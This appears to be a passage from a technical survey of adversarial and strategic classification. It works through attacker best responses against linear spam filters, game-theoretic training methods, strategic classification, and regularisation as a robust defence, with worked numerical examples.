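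Now let the penalty be proportional to the length, which is closest to the wording of the 2014 definition:

−w·δ − λ‖δ‖₂

The best direction is still −w. An attack of length t in that direction lowers the score by t‖w‖₂ and incurs a penalty of λt, so the attacker's net gain is (‖w‖₂ − λ)t. If ‖w‖₂ is below λ, any attack makes the net gain negative, so the attacker does nothing. If ‖w‖₂ is above λ, the net gain grows with t without limit, and no finite attack is optimal. In the example ‖w‖₂ = 5, so the attacker does nothing when λ = 6 and always gains by increasing t when λ = 4. When λ = 5, all lengths are equally good.

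For other norms, the dual norm of w replaces ‖w‖₂. An attacker with an ℓ1 cost compares λ with the largest absolute weight, which is 4 here. At λ = 4.5, this attacker would not attack, but one with an ℓ2 cost would attack without limit. Chan derives the ℓ1 case and concludes that the attacker's problem then has no solution.

An infinite attack is a fault in the model, since a spammer earns no more from a score of −1,000 than from a score of −1. Both messages arrive. Chan presents a fix that Carlini and Wagner used against neural networks, where the attacker's loss is the score while it is positive and zero otherwise. Against a linear classifier, an attacker with λ = 4 then moves exactly to the boundary, and one with λ = 6 still does nothing. But the distance an attacker is willing to move still grows with the score. With λ = 4, an input with score 1,000 moves 200 units to reach the boundary,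 because the model assigns a hundred times more loss to blocking it than to blocking an input with score 10.

A fixed gain B for getting through avoids this. The cheapest evasion has length g(x)/‖w‖₂ and costs λ times that, so the attack is worthwhile only if

g(x) ≤ B‖w‖₂/λ

With B = 10 and λ = 4, the attacker breaks even at the limit, a score of 12.5. Disguising an input with score 10 costs 8 and leaves a profit of 2. Disguising one with score 20 would cost 16, more than B, so the attacker sends it unchanged.

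The next table applies all three payoffs to these two inputs, with λ = 4 throughout.

| Attacker's payoff | Score 10 becomes | Score 20 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear gain, squared penalty | 3.75 | 13.75 |
| Linear gain, proportional penalty | falls without limit | falls without limit |
| Fixed gain of 10, proportional penalty | 0 | 20 |

The fixed gain seems the most plausible of the three for spam, and Dalvi and colleagues used it from the start. They also give a quick test for whether evasion can be ruled out as unprofitable. For every possible change to a single feature, the attacker divides the reduction in the score by the cost of the change. If the largest ratio is smaller than the score divided by the gain, any combination of changes that evades the classifier costs more than the gain, and the attacker can skip the search.

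The same rule appears in research on strategic classification, which studies people who adjust an application for a job or a loan to suit the classifier that will judge it. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) uses a model in which an applicant gains 1 from acceptance and loses c for each unit of Euclidean distance moved. An applicant who would otherwise be rejected therefore moves only if the boundary is less than 1/c away. Anyone the classifier still rejects has reported their true features, because changing them without being accepted would only bring a loss. The paper's algorithm relies on this and requests true labels only for rejected applicants. The inference would fail with a squared penalty and a linear gain, because those attackers alter even inputs that the classifier still blocks.

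A fixed gain also makes the best response discontinuous. An applicant just inside the 1/c limit moves all the way to the boundary, while one just outside does not move at all. A small change in the weights can therefore start or stop an attack, whereas the response −w/λ changes smoothly with w.

### Many small weights

The examples above have two useful features. With thousands, an attacker can change every feature by an amount too small to notice and still move the score a long way. Suppose a classifier has 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01, and the attacker lowers each feature by 0.01. The score falls by

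10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

With only 100 such features, it would have fallen by 0.01. An attacker limited to one feature would need to change it by 100 units to match the effect of the 10,000 small changes.

The changes have to line up with the weights. If the attacker moved each feature up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.01, a hundredth as much as with aligned changes. A linear classifier that tolerates random noise well can therefore still be vulnerable to deliberate changes of the same size.

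Whether the attack counts as small depends on the norm. Its ℓ∞ size is 0.01, but its Euclidean length is 1 and its ℓ1 size is 100. Measured by ℓ1, it is as large as changing one feature by 100 units, so the attacker gains nothing from having so many features.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this arithmetic well known. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes to an image can fool neural networks because the networks behave too much like linear classifiers. Researchers had previously speculated that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. If n weights have an average magnitude of m and the attacker changes every feature by ε, the score moves by εmn, which grows with n while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography", since a signal that happens to match the weights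 can outweigh much larger signals in the same image.

Goodfellow and colleagues' simplest test used logistic regression to tell handwritten threes from sevens, in images of 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. The classifier got 1.6% of the original images wrong. After every pixel was changed by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight, it got 99% wrong. For a linear classifier, this change is exactly the best response under an ℓ∞ budget. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but they point out that people can still read the digits easily.

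Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raised the good objection that more features increase the original score as well as the attack's effect on it. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, both grow in proportion to n and the attacker is no better off. They enlarged the threes and sevens from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which multiplied the number of features by about 51, and trained a linear SVM on each version. They needed perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones to make 99% of the test digits fail. Both lengths correspond to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

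They also built a problem with 10,000 features on which a linear classifier has no such weakness. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained SVM ignores the left half and gives the pixels in the right half almost equal weights. If those 5,000 weights are all 1 and the boundary lies midway between the classes, an image with a white right half scores 2,500, and the smallest ℓ∞ attack that reaches the boundary darkens each pixel in that half by 2,500/5,000 = 0.5. This turns the right half grey, and a person would also place the image between the two classes.

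Under the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest perturbation that evades a linear classifier has size g(x)/‖w‖₁, where g(x) is the score and w is the weight vector. Extra features raise the denominator, so evasion becomes easier unless the score grows at the same rate. The score does grow at that rate when the new features repeat the evidence of the old ones, as in an enlarged image. It grows more slowly when the contributions of different features largely cancel. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the Euclidean version, in which small perturbations are enough if |w·x| is far below ‖w‖ (the classifier there has no bias). This is likely in high dimensions if the weights point in a random direction, but training does not choose weights at random. High dimension alone is therefore not enough to make a linear classifier fragile.

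*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions. This is further evidence against the linear explanation for neural networks, but it doesn't change the arithmetic for linear classifiers.

### Features with limits

The formulas assume that a feature can take any value, but word counts cannot fall below zero, and pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Suppose the first feature in the example is a word count of 2. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks lower it by less than 2, so they are still possible if the second feature can be lowered far enough and fractional values are allowed. The ℓ1 attack would lower it by 2.5, which is impossible. The attacker can instead remove both occurrences of the word, which lowers the score by 8 points, and lower the second feature by 0.67 to remove the remaining 2. The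 total change rises from 2.5 to 2.67, and the attack now changes two features instead of one.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, prove the general rule for features between 0 and 1. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget pushes the feature with the largest absolute weight to its limit, then the next, and so on until the budget runs out. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move by 0.5 on average, and Croce and Hein calculate that the expected number changed is somewhat more than twice the budget. A budget of 12 therefore changes somewhat more than 24 values on average, which is many more than one but still under 1% of the 3,072 in the small colour images they used.

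Sometimes an attacker can change a feature in only one direction. Demontis and colleagues study a detector of malicious PDF files that counts keywords, each of which stands for an action performed by an object in the file. An attacker can easily add keywords but can't simply remove them without breaking the file. Only features with negative weights are then useful, and an attacker minimizing the ℓ1 size of the change adds copies of the keyword with the most negative weight. Against w = (4, 3, 0), this attacker could do nothing, because no addition lowers the score.

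Binary features restrict the attacker further. The attacker can lower the score only by deleting positively weighted words from the message or adding negatively weighted words that it lacks. If all changes cost the same, the best response is to make the changes that lower the score most first, until the message passes. Lowd and Meek used this greedy procedure to compute the lowest possible cost in their experiments.

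The attacker also can't make many small changes when features are binary, because each feature either flips or stays the same. With 10,000 binary features of weight 0.01, lowering the score by 1 takes 100 flips, each of which a reader might notice. An ℓ∞ limit is of little use here, because a limit below 1 rules out every flip and a limit of 1 allows all of them at once.

If the changes have different costs, the greedy procedure can fail. Suppose the score is 5 and the spammer has three possible changes:

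- A lowers the score by 4 and costs 3
- B lowers it by 3 and costs 2.50
- C lowers it by 5 and costs 4.50

A offers the largest reduction per unit of cost, so a greedy spammer starts with A, still needs one more point, and adds B for a total cost of 5.50. C alone would have been enough, at a cost of 4.50. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the best set of indivisible items. Dalvi and colleagues show that it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. They therefore round the score reductions to whole numbers and solve the rounded problem exactly. In their tests, finding the best attack took under 5 milliseconds per email when every added word cost the same, and around 500 milliseconds when the cost depended on the number of characters.

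With binary features, changing a feature may never help the attacker, even if its weight is non-zero. For example, if three words have weights of 4, 3 and 0.1 and the bias is −3.5, the score without the third word is −3.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 3.5, depending on which of the first two words occur. Including the third word adds only 0.1, which never changes the sign of the score. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given feature can ever make a difference is NP-complete. With continuous features, it is enough to check whether the weight is zero.

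## Training a classifier against its opponent's best response

A designer who can predict how the attacker will respond to any set of weights can choose the weights with that response in mind. Retraining once on attacked messages is not enough, because the new weights give the attacker a reason to change the messages again. Game-theoretic training methods search for weights that still work after the attacker responds. Liu and Chawla, two of the three researchers who later named the dense feature attack, published one such method in 2010. Brückner and Scheffer published another in 2011, in which the players move in the opposite order.

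### One shift for all inputs

In Liu and Chawla's game, the attacker chooses a single vector α and adds it to the inputs. Every feature may change, and the attacker pays λ′αᵀα, the squared Euclidean length of the shift multiplied by a constant λ′. The players share one objective, which the attacker wants to make large and the designer wants to make small:

max over α, min over w: average loss on the shifted inputs + λwᵀw − λ′αᵀα

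The attacker moves first, so the designer sees the shift before choosing w. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker's penalty nominally counts as a gain for the designer. This does not affect training, because the penalty does not depend on w. For a fixed α, the designer trains an ordinary regularised classifier on the shifted data.

Giving every message the same shift doesn't restrict an attacker with a linear gain and a squared penalty, who would shift all malicious inputs equally anyway. It also keeps the attacker's problem small, since with 20 features the attacker chooses 20 numbers, however many messages there are.

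Liu and Chawla's algorithm finds the adversary's best shift against the current weights, retrains the classifier on the shifted data, and repeats. If the process converges, the shift and the weights are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium.

Liu and Chawla tested the method on synthetic and real data and concluded that equilibrium classifiers are more robust to later manipulation of the data.

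### Two peaks in the attacker's payoff

The claim that the algorithm finds an equilibrium relies on the attacker's objective being concave in α. A concave function has no separate peaks, so a method that keeps climbing ends up at the highest point. But the objective combines a convex loss with a concave quadratic penalty, so it may not be concave.

For the logistic loss the question comes down to the length of w. In the direction of w, the average loss curves upwards by at most ‖w‖²/4, and the penalty curves downwards by 2λ′. The attacker's objective is therefore certain to be concave if

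‖w‖² ≤ 8λ′

Under Liu and Chawla's settings, ‖w‖ ≤ 2 is sufficient. The game does not enforce this limit, although a strong regulariser may keep the weights within it in practice.

An example with a single feature shows what can happen when the weight is above the limit. Let λ′ be 1/2, which also gives a limit of 2, and let the weight be 4. A malicious input has a score of 7.

| The attacker lowers the feature by | New score | Loss | Penalty | Payoff |
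|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 4 | −9 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The opponent's best response is to lower the feature by about 4. A hill-climbing algorithm that starts from no shift will stop almost immediately, because the penalty for a small shift exceeds the gain.

The position of the best shift is also restricted. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

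α = c·w/(2λ′)

where c averages the slopes of the loss and lies between −1 and 1. An optimal shift is therefore parallel to w, and with λ′ = 1/2 it is never longer than w.

If the weights stay within the limit, the equilibrium claim is sound, because the objective is convex in w and concave in α, and the order of moves does not affect the result. Above the limit, an equilibrium may still exist, but the concavity argument does not prove it, and the algorithm may stop at a shift that is only locally optimal. This does not invalidate Liu and Chawla's experimental results, since a classifier can withstand manipulated data whether or not it is part of an equilibrium.

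Brückner and Scheffer ran into the same problem when they considered an attacker who only wants to harm the designer. Such an attacker's loss is the negative of the designer's, and the two can't both be convex unless they are linear. For their main result, they gave the attacker a separate convex loss.

### When the filter comes first

In Brückner and Scheffer's game, the designer publishes the weights w, and then the sender transforms the messages. Training is therefore a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another, because the designer can evaluate each candidate w only after computing the best attack against it. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, even when all the objectives and constraints are linear.

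The squared cost makes the inner problem manageable. The best response moves each input xᵢ along the weight vector, to xᵢ + τᵢw, so a single number τᵢ describes the whole change to a message. One of their email collections has 541,713 features, and the designer would otherwise have to keep track of that many changes per message. The move alters the score by τᵢ‖w‖². If all messages matter equally, the designer's problem becomes

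minimise over w and τ: average of ℓ(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖w‖²

where ℓ is the designer's loss, and each τᵢ has to satisfy the condition for the sender's best response:

τᵢ = −m′(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖²)/λ

Here m′ is the slope of the sender's loss and λ sets the penalty for changes. The sender now enters the problem only through one equation per message.

If the sender's loss is simply the score, its slope is 1 and every τᵢ equals −1/λ. All scores then fall by the same amount, κ = ‖w‖²/λ. An SVM normally asks spam to score at least 1 and legitimate mail to score at most −1. To get these scores after the shift, the designer has to ask for more beforehand:

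- spam must score at least 1 + κ
- legitimate mail must score at most −(1 − κ)

The two classes thus have margins of 1 + κ and 1 − κ. For the weights (4, 3, 0) and λ = 4, used in the previous section, κ is 6.25, so spam must score at least 7.25 before the attack, while legitimate mail may score as high as 5.25. Brückner and Scheffer point out that this is the SVM with uneven margins, which other researchers had already introduced for sorting Chinese documents. As the penalty λ on changes grows, κ approaches zero and the method reduces to the ordinary SVM.

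The legitimate margin is smaller because this model treats all senders as one player, so honest senders lower their scores too. If the classifier has an unregularised bias, the designer can therefore cancel the attack by adding κ to the bias, and the best weights are those of an ordinary SVM. The game affects the weights only because Brückner and Scheffer's classifiers have no separate bias. If only spammers shifted their messages, changing the bias would not be enough, because the attack would push the two classes closer together.

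### Four collections of email

Brückner and Scheffer tested their method on mail that arrived after the training period. They used four collections:

| Collection | Emails | Features | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email service provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | 2007–2010 |
| Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | 266,378 | 1999–2006 |
| Private mail and newsletters | 108,178 | 582,100 | 2005–2010 |
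| TREC 2007, a public benchmark | 75,496 | 214,839 | three months of 2007 |

They repeatedly drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages for training from the 4,000 oldest emails in each collection. They split the remaining mail into 20 successive periods and compared the methods in each period by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. This gave 80 comparisons for each pair of methods across the four collections. The next table shows how often the method in the row was significantly better and how often it was significantly worse.

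| Method | Against SVM | Against logistic regression | Against the Nash method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer leads, logistic sender loss | 69–6 | 57–5 | 16–14 |
| Designer leads, linear sender loss | 54–6 | 48–6 | 17–33 |
| Designer leads, purely hostile sender | 50–8 | 29–0 | 2–57 |
| Nash method (simultaneous moves) | 72–0 | 72–0 | – |

Preparing for an attacker clearly helped. The choice between a Stackelberg and a Nash game mattered far less, since the best Stackelberg method beat the Nash method 16 times and lost 14 times. The Nash method was more reliable against ordinary classifiers. The model with a purely hostile sender did worst of the game models, which fits Brückner and Scheffer's view that zero-sum models are too pessimistic. But that model also lacks the smooth, convex structure of the others, so its poor results may be partly because it is harder to solve.

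On TREC 2007, most methods performed about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer attribute this to the short collection period, in which spam had little time to change. The game models' advantage also shrank as the training set grew, and their extra computing time increased.

The spammers in these collections had not seen the filters under test and were trying to get past the filters in use when they sent their mail. The experiment therefore measures whether training for a hypothetical attack helps a filter stay accurate over time. It doesn't test whether real spammers would respond to a new filter by shifting their messages along w.

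For the sender's side there is only a simulation, whose word counts for spam appeared in the previous section. The full results also cover legitimate mail:

| Penalty on changes | Word changes per spam message | Word changes per legitimate message |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.2 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| 1,024 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The model gave both kinds of sender the same cost, but honest senders rarely changed anything because the logistic loss is nearly flat for low scores.

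### The order of moves

Brückner and Scheffer have the designer move first because a spammer can experiment with a filter before settling on a message template. They object to games like Liu and Chawla's, arguing that no attacker announces how future messages will differ from current ones. If one did, the designer would only need to train a classifier on the transformed data, which is an ordinary learning problem.

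Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, defend the opposite order, in which the attacker moves first against an existing filter. The attacker changes the messages, and the designer retunes the filter after noticing that the data have changed. Their example is software that sends spam from hijacked computers, and a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails. The attacker can avoid the alarm by sending fewer emails, but earns less. If the designer lowers the limit, the detector raises false alarms about legitimate machines. At some point, neither side gains by changing its strategy. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues want to know the detector's accuracy at that point so that a designer can decide whether a feature is worth measuring before investing in it.

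The two sides are partly answering different questions. A designer about to release a filter that can't be replaced soon needs to know how it will perform once spammers have adapted, while one who retunes constantly cares more about the state the adjustments end in.

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, generalize this into a rule that the player who updates less often is the leader. If a spam filter stays unchanged for months, spammers have time to find the best response to it, so the designer leads. If the designer retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week, the messages face the retrained filter for most of the week. A sensible spammer then has to anticipate the retraining, which makes the spammer the leader. The paper proves that gradual learning converges to the corresponding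 Stackelberg equilibrium in each case, provided that one player is sufficiently faster and the losses meet certain conditions.

They also give an example in which people act first and a faster algorithm responds. Ride-sharing drivers have sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing system to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on.

A player can do better by following than by leading. In a zero-sum game, following is never worse, because the follower can respond to what the leader has done. In other games, either role may be better. In the first section's game with lenient and strict filters, the designer does better by following. When the designer leads, the strict filter deters disguise, and the payoffs are 2 for the designer and 0 for the spammer. When the spammer leads, the spammer's best commitment is to send plain spam. The designer then responds with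 the lenient filter, which raises the designer's payoff to 3 and leaves the spammer's at 0.

Zrnic and colleagues find a stronger result for a model in which the designer uses logistic regression and people alter their features to get a better prediction. In that model, both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the people lead. An email provider may thus do better by retraining quickly than by designing a robust filter and leaving it in place, if it can retrain faster than spammers adapt.

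### Simultaneous moves

The Nash method in the email comparison came from *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009). They presented a theorem that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if the losses are twice differentiable, one rises and the other falls with the score, and the possible weights and transformations meet certain conditions.

A unique equilibrium matters because the players can't coordinate. If there are two equilibria, the designer may prepare for one while the attacker plays the other, and the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and Scheffer add that the Nash filter is safe only if the attacker is rational enough to play the equilibrium and learns nothing about the filter beforehand. A spammer who can send test messages violates the second condition, since the results reveal information about the filter.

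The 2009 proof turned out to be wrong. Kanzow, a mathematician, noticed that it inferred a property of a sum of two matrices from the eigenvalues of each, which is not valid in general. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, replaced the theorem with a version that has stricter conditions. An equilibrium exists if

- both losses are convex and twice continuously differentiable in the score
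- both penalties are smooth and strongly convex, as squared norms are
- each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set

Several equilibria can exist under these conditions. For uniqueness, the two losses also need the same curvature at every score, and the product of the players' penalty weights has to be large enough. Uniqueness also requires a technical condition, which holds if the penalty for changing one message doesn't depend on the other messages. The logistic losses in the 2011 game meet the curvature condition. If every message counts equally and both penalties have the squared form used there, a product of at least 1 is large enough. When the sender's penalty weight is small, the designer therefore has to penalise large classifier weights more heavily to be sure of a single equilibrium.

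The set must be convex, which excludes features that only record whether a word occurs. Brückner and colleagues suggest letting the sender choose fractional values as well. The resulting filter is more conservative than necessary, because it guards against messages that nobody can write, but less conservative than one built for the worst case.

With other payoffs, the designer has to randomise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies an attacker who earns a reward that depends on the attack and loses a fixed amount if the classifier detects it. The attacker keeps the reward even if detected, as when a malicious app earns money before the app store removes it.

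The detector of hijacked computers shows why a fixed rule may not last in such a game. If the limit is 100 emails a day, the attacker sends 100. The designer then prefers a limit of 99, so long as it doesn't add too many false alarms, and the attacker goes down to 99. Eventually, the limit is so low that the attacker prefers to send as many emails as possible and accept detection. The low limit then only causes false alarms, so the designer raises it and the cycle starts again.

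Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the designer can consider only rules that put a threshold on the attacker's reward, and choose among them at random. The attacker also randomises, imitating ordinary users within the range of the most rewarding attacks. The shape of the classifier's boundary therefore depends on the attacker's reward, whereas a linear classifier's boundary has a fixed shape.

### Players who take turns

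Even a unique equilibrium is of limited use if the players can't find it. The obvious way to look for it is to have the players take turns responding to each other, as when a company keeps retraining its filter on the latest attacks. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove that this method can fail to find the equilibrium even for a linear classifier.

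Balcan and colleagues' attacker faces no penalty for changing features but has an ℓ∞ budget, so it can move every feature of every input by up to ε. The features are independent within each class, and feature i has mean μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other. If |μᵢ| is at most ε, the attacker can move each class's mean for that feature to zero or past it, and the feature is called non-robust.

Suppose a feature averages 0.1 among malicious inputs and −0.1 among legitimate ones, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.3 in each input. Ordinary training gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker then moves the malicious average to −0.2 and the legitimate average to 0.2. Retraining on these data produces a negative weight, because the feature is now higher in legitimate inputs. The attacker's best response to a negative weight is to raise the feature in malicious inputs, from the original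 average of 0.1 to 0.4, and the next round of training makes the weight positive again.

Setting the feature's weight to zero would end the cycle, but the designer has no reason to do so when the latest data make the feature look informative. Balcan and colleagues show that with enough non-robust features and strong enough regularisation, the classifier keeps relying on those features and its weights never converge. The game still has a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features zero weight.

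A squared cost removes the sudden reversals, because the attack then shrinks along with the weight, but it does not guarantee convergence. Suppose a feature's average is 1 for malicious inputs and −1 for legitimate ones, retraining sets its weight w to the malicious average after the last attack, and the attacker reduces this average by w/λ. With λ = 2, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, approaching the equilibrium of 2/3. With λ = 0.5, they are 1, −1, 3 and −5, moving away from the equilibrium of 1/3. Alternating play converges here only if λ is greater than 1, because a smaller λ lets the attacker change the feature more for the same weight, and each player then overreacts to the other's last move.

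Liu and Chawla's algorithm also alternates between updating the attack and updating the classifier, so it needs a separate argument that it will stop. For linear classifiers, a simple alternative is to substitute the formula for the attack into the loss and minimise the result over the weights w, instead of treating the last attack as fixed. Balcan and colleagues also examine this method, which gives a robust classifier under their assumptions and is closely related to ordinary regularisation.

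### A stricter threshold

In the games with smooth losses, the attacker always gains from a small fall in the score. If the attacker cares only about being accepted, the designer's best response may be much simpler. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) study this case in *Strategic Classification*, with applicants rather than spammers as the attackers. Their opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because this number predicts success. Parents who find out can buy large numbers of books that nobody reads.

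The players are a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who may then change the input at a cost. The Contestant receives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and so changes the input only if doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. The Jury's payoff is the probability of classifying the original input correctly.

The remedy is for the Jury to set a threshold higher than the standard it wants. Suppose that a school wants pupils from homes with at least 100 books, and that each book costs 0.04. A family will buy at most 49 books to get in, because 50 would cost 2, the entire gain from admission. The school can therefore set the threshold at 149. A family with 100 books will buy 49 and get in, while a family with 99 would need 50 and won't buy any.

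The same reasoning works for a linear spam filter and a Euclidean cost. The previous section had a spammer with a gain of 10, a cost of 4 per unit of distance, and weights (4, 3, 0), for whom evasion paid only up to a score of 12.5. A designer who wants to stop every message with a positive score can add 12.5 to the bias:

| Original score | Score under the stricter filter | Cost of getting through | Result |
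|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (spam) | 17.5 | 14 | the sender gives up |
| −5 (legitimate) | 7.5 | 6 | the sender edits the message |
| −20 (legitimate) | −7.5 | 0 | the message passes unchanged |

The filter classifies every message correctly, even though it looks far too strict. This requires honest senders to know the filter, have the same gain and cost as spammers, and be willing to edit their mail. If they don't edit it, the filter blocks all legitimate mail with original scores between −12.5 and 0. Honest senders near the old boundary are worse off either way. Editing uses up 6 of the 10 points that delivery is worth for a sender with a score of −5, and nearly all 10 for one just below zero.

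*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines a classifier's social burden as the average cost that deserving people must bear to get accepted. If half of all legitimate messages score −5 and half score −20, the burden in the example is 3 per message. The ordinary filter imposes no burden, but it lets much of the spam through after editing. The designer's accuracy therefore trades off against low costs for honest senders, and a game that counts only classification errors ignores those costs.

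A designer rarely knows the true boundary and has to learn it from examples. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for separable costs, where the cost of a change is a function of the new input minus a function of the old one, or zero if that is negative. Buying books has a separable cost, since only the additional books cost anything. Euclidean distance is not separable, so their method does not cover Brückner and Scheffer's game. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises the assumption as unrealistic because it implies that, for any two inputs, changing one into the other must be free in at least one direction. This does not hold if, for example, a spammer incurs a cost both for adding a word and for removing it.

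Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their cost function reflected the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a review, so removing a link to malware, for example, had a high cost. Their classifier did better than an SVM even when spammers manipulated the reviews only a little and the assumed costs were substantially wrong. Since they simulated the manipulation, the test is stronger evidence that the method tolerates errors in its model of spammers' behavior than that the model is accurate.

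### Games that a computer can solve

Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, finding even a close approximation to the best classifier is NP-hard. This remains true when the cost is a metric, meaning that it is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) responds to this difficulty by defining a local optimum for strategic classification, a less demanding goal than the best classifier overall. Performative prediction is the study of models whose release changes the data they are later applied to. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats Stackelberg games as a special case in which the leader chooses the weights and the follower's best response determines the new data.

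One dense attack game does have an efficient solution. In the least-squares Stackelberg prediction game, both players use squared losses. The sender wants input xᵢ to receive a score of zᵢ, and chooses the altered input x̂ᵢ to minimise

(w·x̂ᵢ − zᵢ)² + γ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The best response again moves the input along w. After the move, the score is a weighted average of the original score and the one the sender wants:

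new score = (w·xᵢ + a·zᵢ)/(1 + a), with a = ‖w‖²/γ

Suppose a message scores 10 under the weights (4, 3, 0) and the sender wants it to score −2. With γ = 25, a is 1 and the score falls to 4. With γ = 5, a is 5 and the score falls to 0. Larger weights give the sender more influence over the score, as does a smaller penalty γ on changes.

The designer wants these new scores to be close to the true labels yᵢ. Because w appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the problem is not convex. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) nevertheless converts it into convex programs of standard types, which a computer can solve to the global optimum. They become expensive when there are many features. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) found a more convenient form by changing the variables to

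w̃ = 2w/(√γ·(1 + a)) and ã = (a − 1)/(a + 1)

The squares of these new variables add up to 1, so every choice of weights corresponds to a point on a sphere. The new scores are linear in the new variables, and the designer only has to solve a least-squares problem on that sphere. The surface of a sphere isn't a convex set, but this kind of problem has a convex dual with the same optimal value, so the designer can find the global optimum.

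Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, simplified the computation further. Their algorithm repeatedly solves a system of linear equations, rescales a vector to length 1, and updates a correction for the difference between the two results. The matrix in the linear system never changes, so the algorithm factorises it only once. In their experiments the method was as accurate as the best existing solvers and much faster, especially on data with many features and mostly zero entries.

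The squared loss makes the method efficient but the spammer less plausible, because it penalises scores below the sender's target as well as above it. If a spam message already scores −6 and the target is −2, the model predicts that the sender will spend effort raising the score, making the message look more like spam. The logistic loss in Brückner and Scheffer's game avoids this mistake, but their solver guarantees only a local optimum.

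## Regularisation as a defence against a bounded attack

An attacker who can change each input only up to a fixed limit is easier to train against than one who weighs effort against gain. In the worst case, the attack lowers the classifier's margin by the same amount on every input, and this amount depends only on the weights. The designer can subtract it from the margin in the training loss and minimise that loss directly. The subtracted term is a norm of the weights, which designers already penalise to prevent overfitting, so an ordinary regulariser also defends against some kind of attacker, which depends on the choice of norm.

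### The worst-case margin

The margin of an input is y·g(x), which is positive when the classifier is right. Suppose an attacker can add any perturbation δ of size at most ε, which changes the margin by y·(w·δ). By the definition of the dual norm, w·δ lies between −ε‖w‖* and ε‖w‖*, and the attacker can reach either end. The lowest possible margin is therefore

y·g(x) − ε‖w‖*

The table applies this to the weights w = (4, 3, 0) with ε = 0.5, for an input whose margin is 3 before the attack.

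| Norm that limits the attack | Dual norm of w | Fall in margin | Margin after attack | Hinge loss after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Only the ℓ∞ attack gets this input misclassified.

Since the hinge and logistic losses never fall when the margin falls, the attack that lowers the margin most also does the most damage to the loss. Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, write out this attack for both losses and any norm. Training on inputs in their worst-case positions, known as adversarial training, then amounts to minimising

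Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ·g(xᵢ) − ε‖w‖*)

where ℓ is the loss as a function of the margin. This problem is convex in w and b, so it has no misleading local optima. It also avoids the endless cycles that can arise when the players take turns.

The formula applies the attack to legitimate inputs too, moving them towards the malicious side. No honest sender tries to make an email look like spam, so a designer could set the bound to ε for spam and zero for legitimate mail. Most of the theory uses the same ε for both.

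### One budget for the whole training set

Xu and colleagues proved that a slightly different attacker leads exactly to the standard regularised SVM. Their attacker has a total budget c to divide among all the training inputs, so that Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c. The theorem requires the hinge loss and training data that no linear classifier can separate without error. Under these conditions, for every w and b,

worst-case total hinge loss = ordinary total hinge loss + c‖w‖*

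Robust training and ordinary training with a norm penalty are then the same problem.

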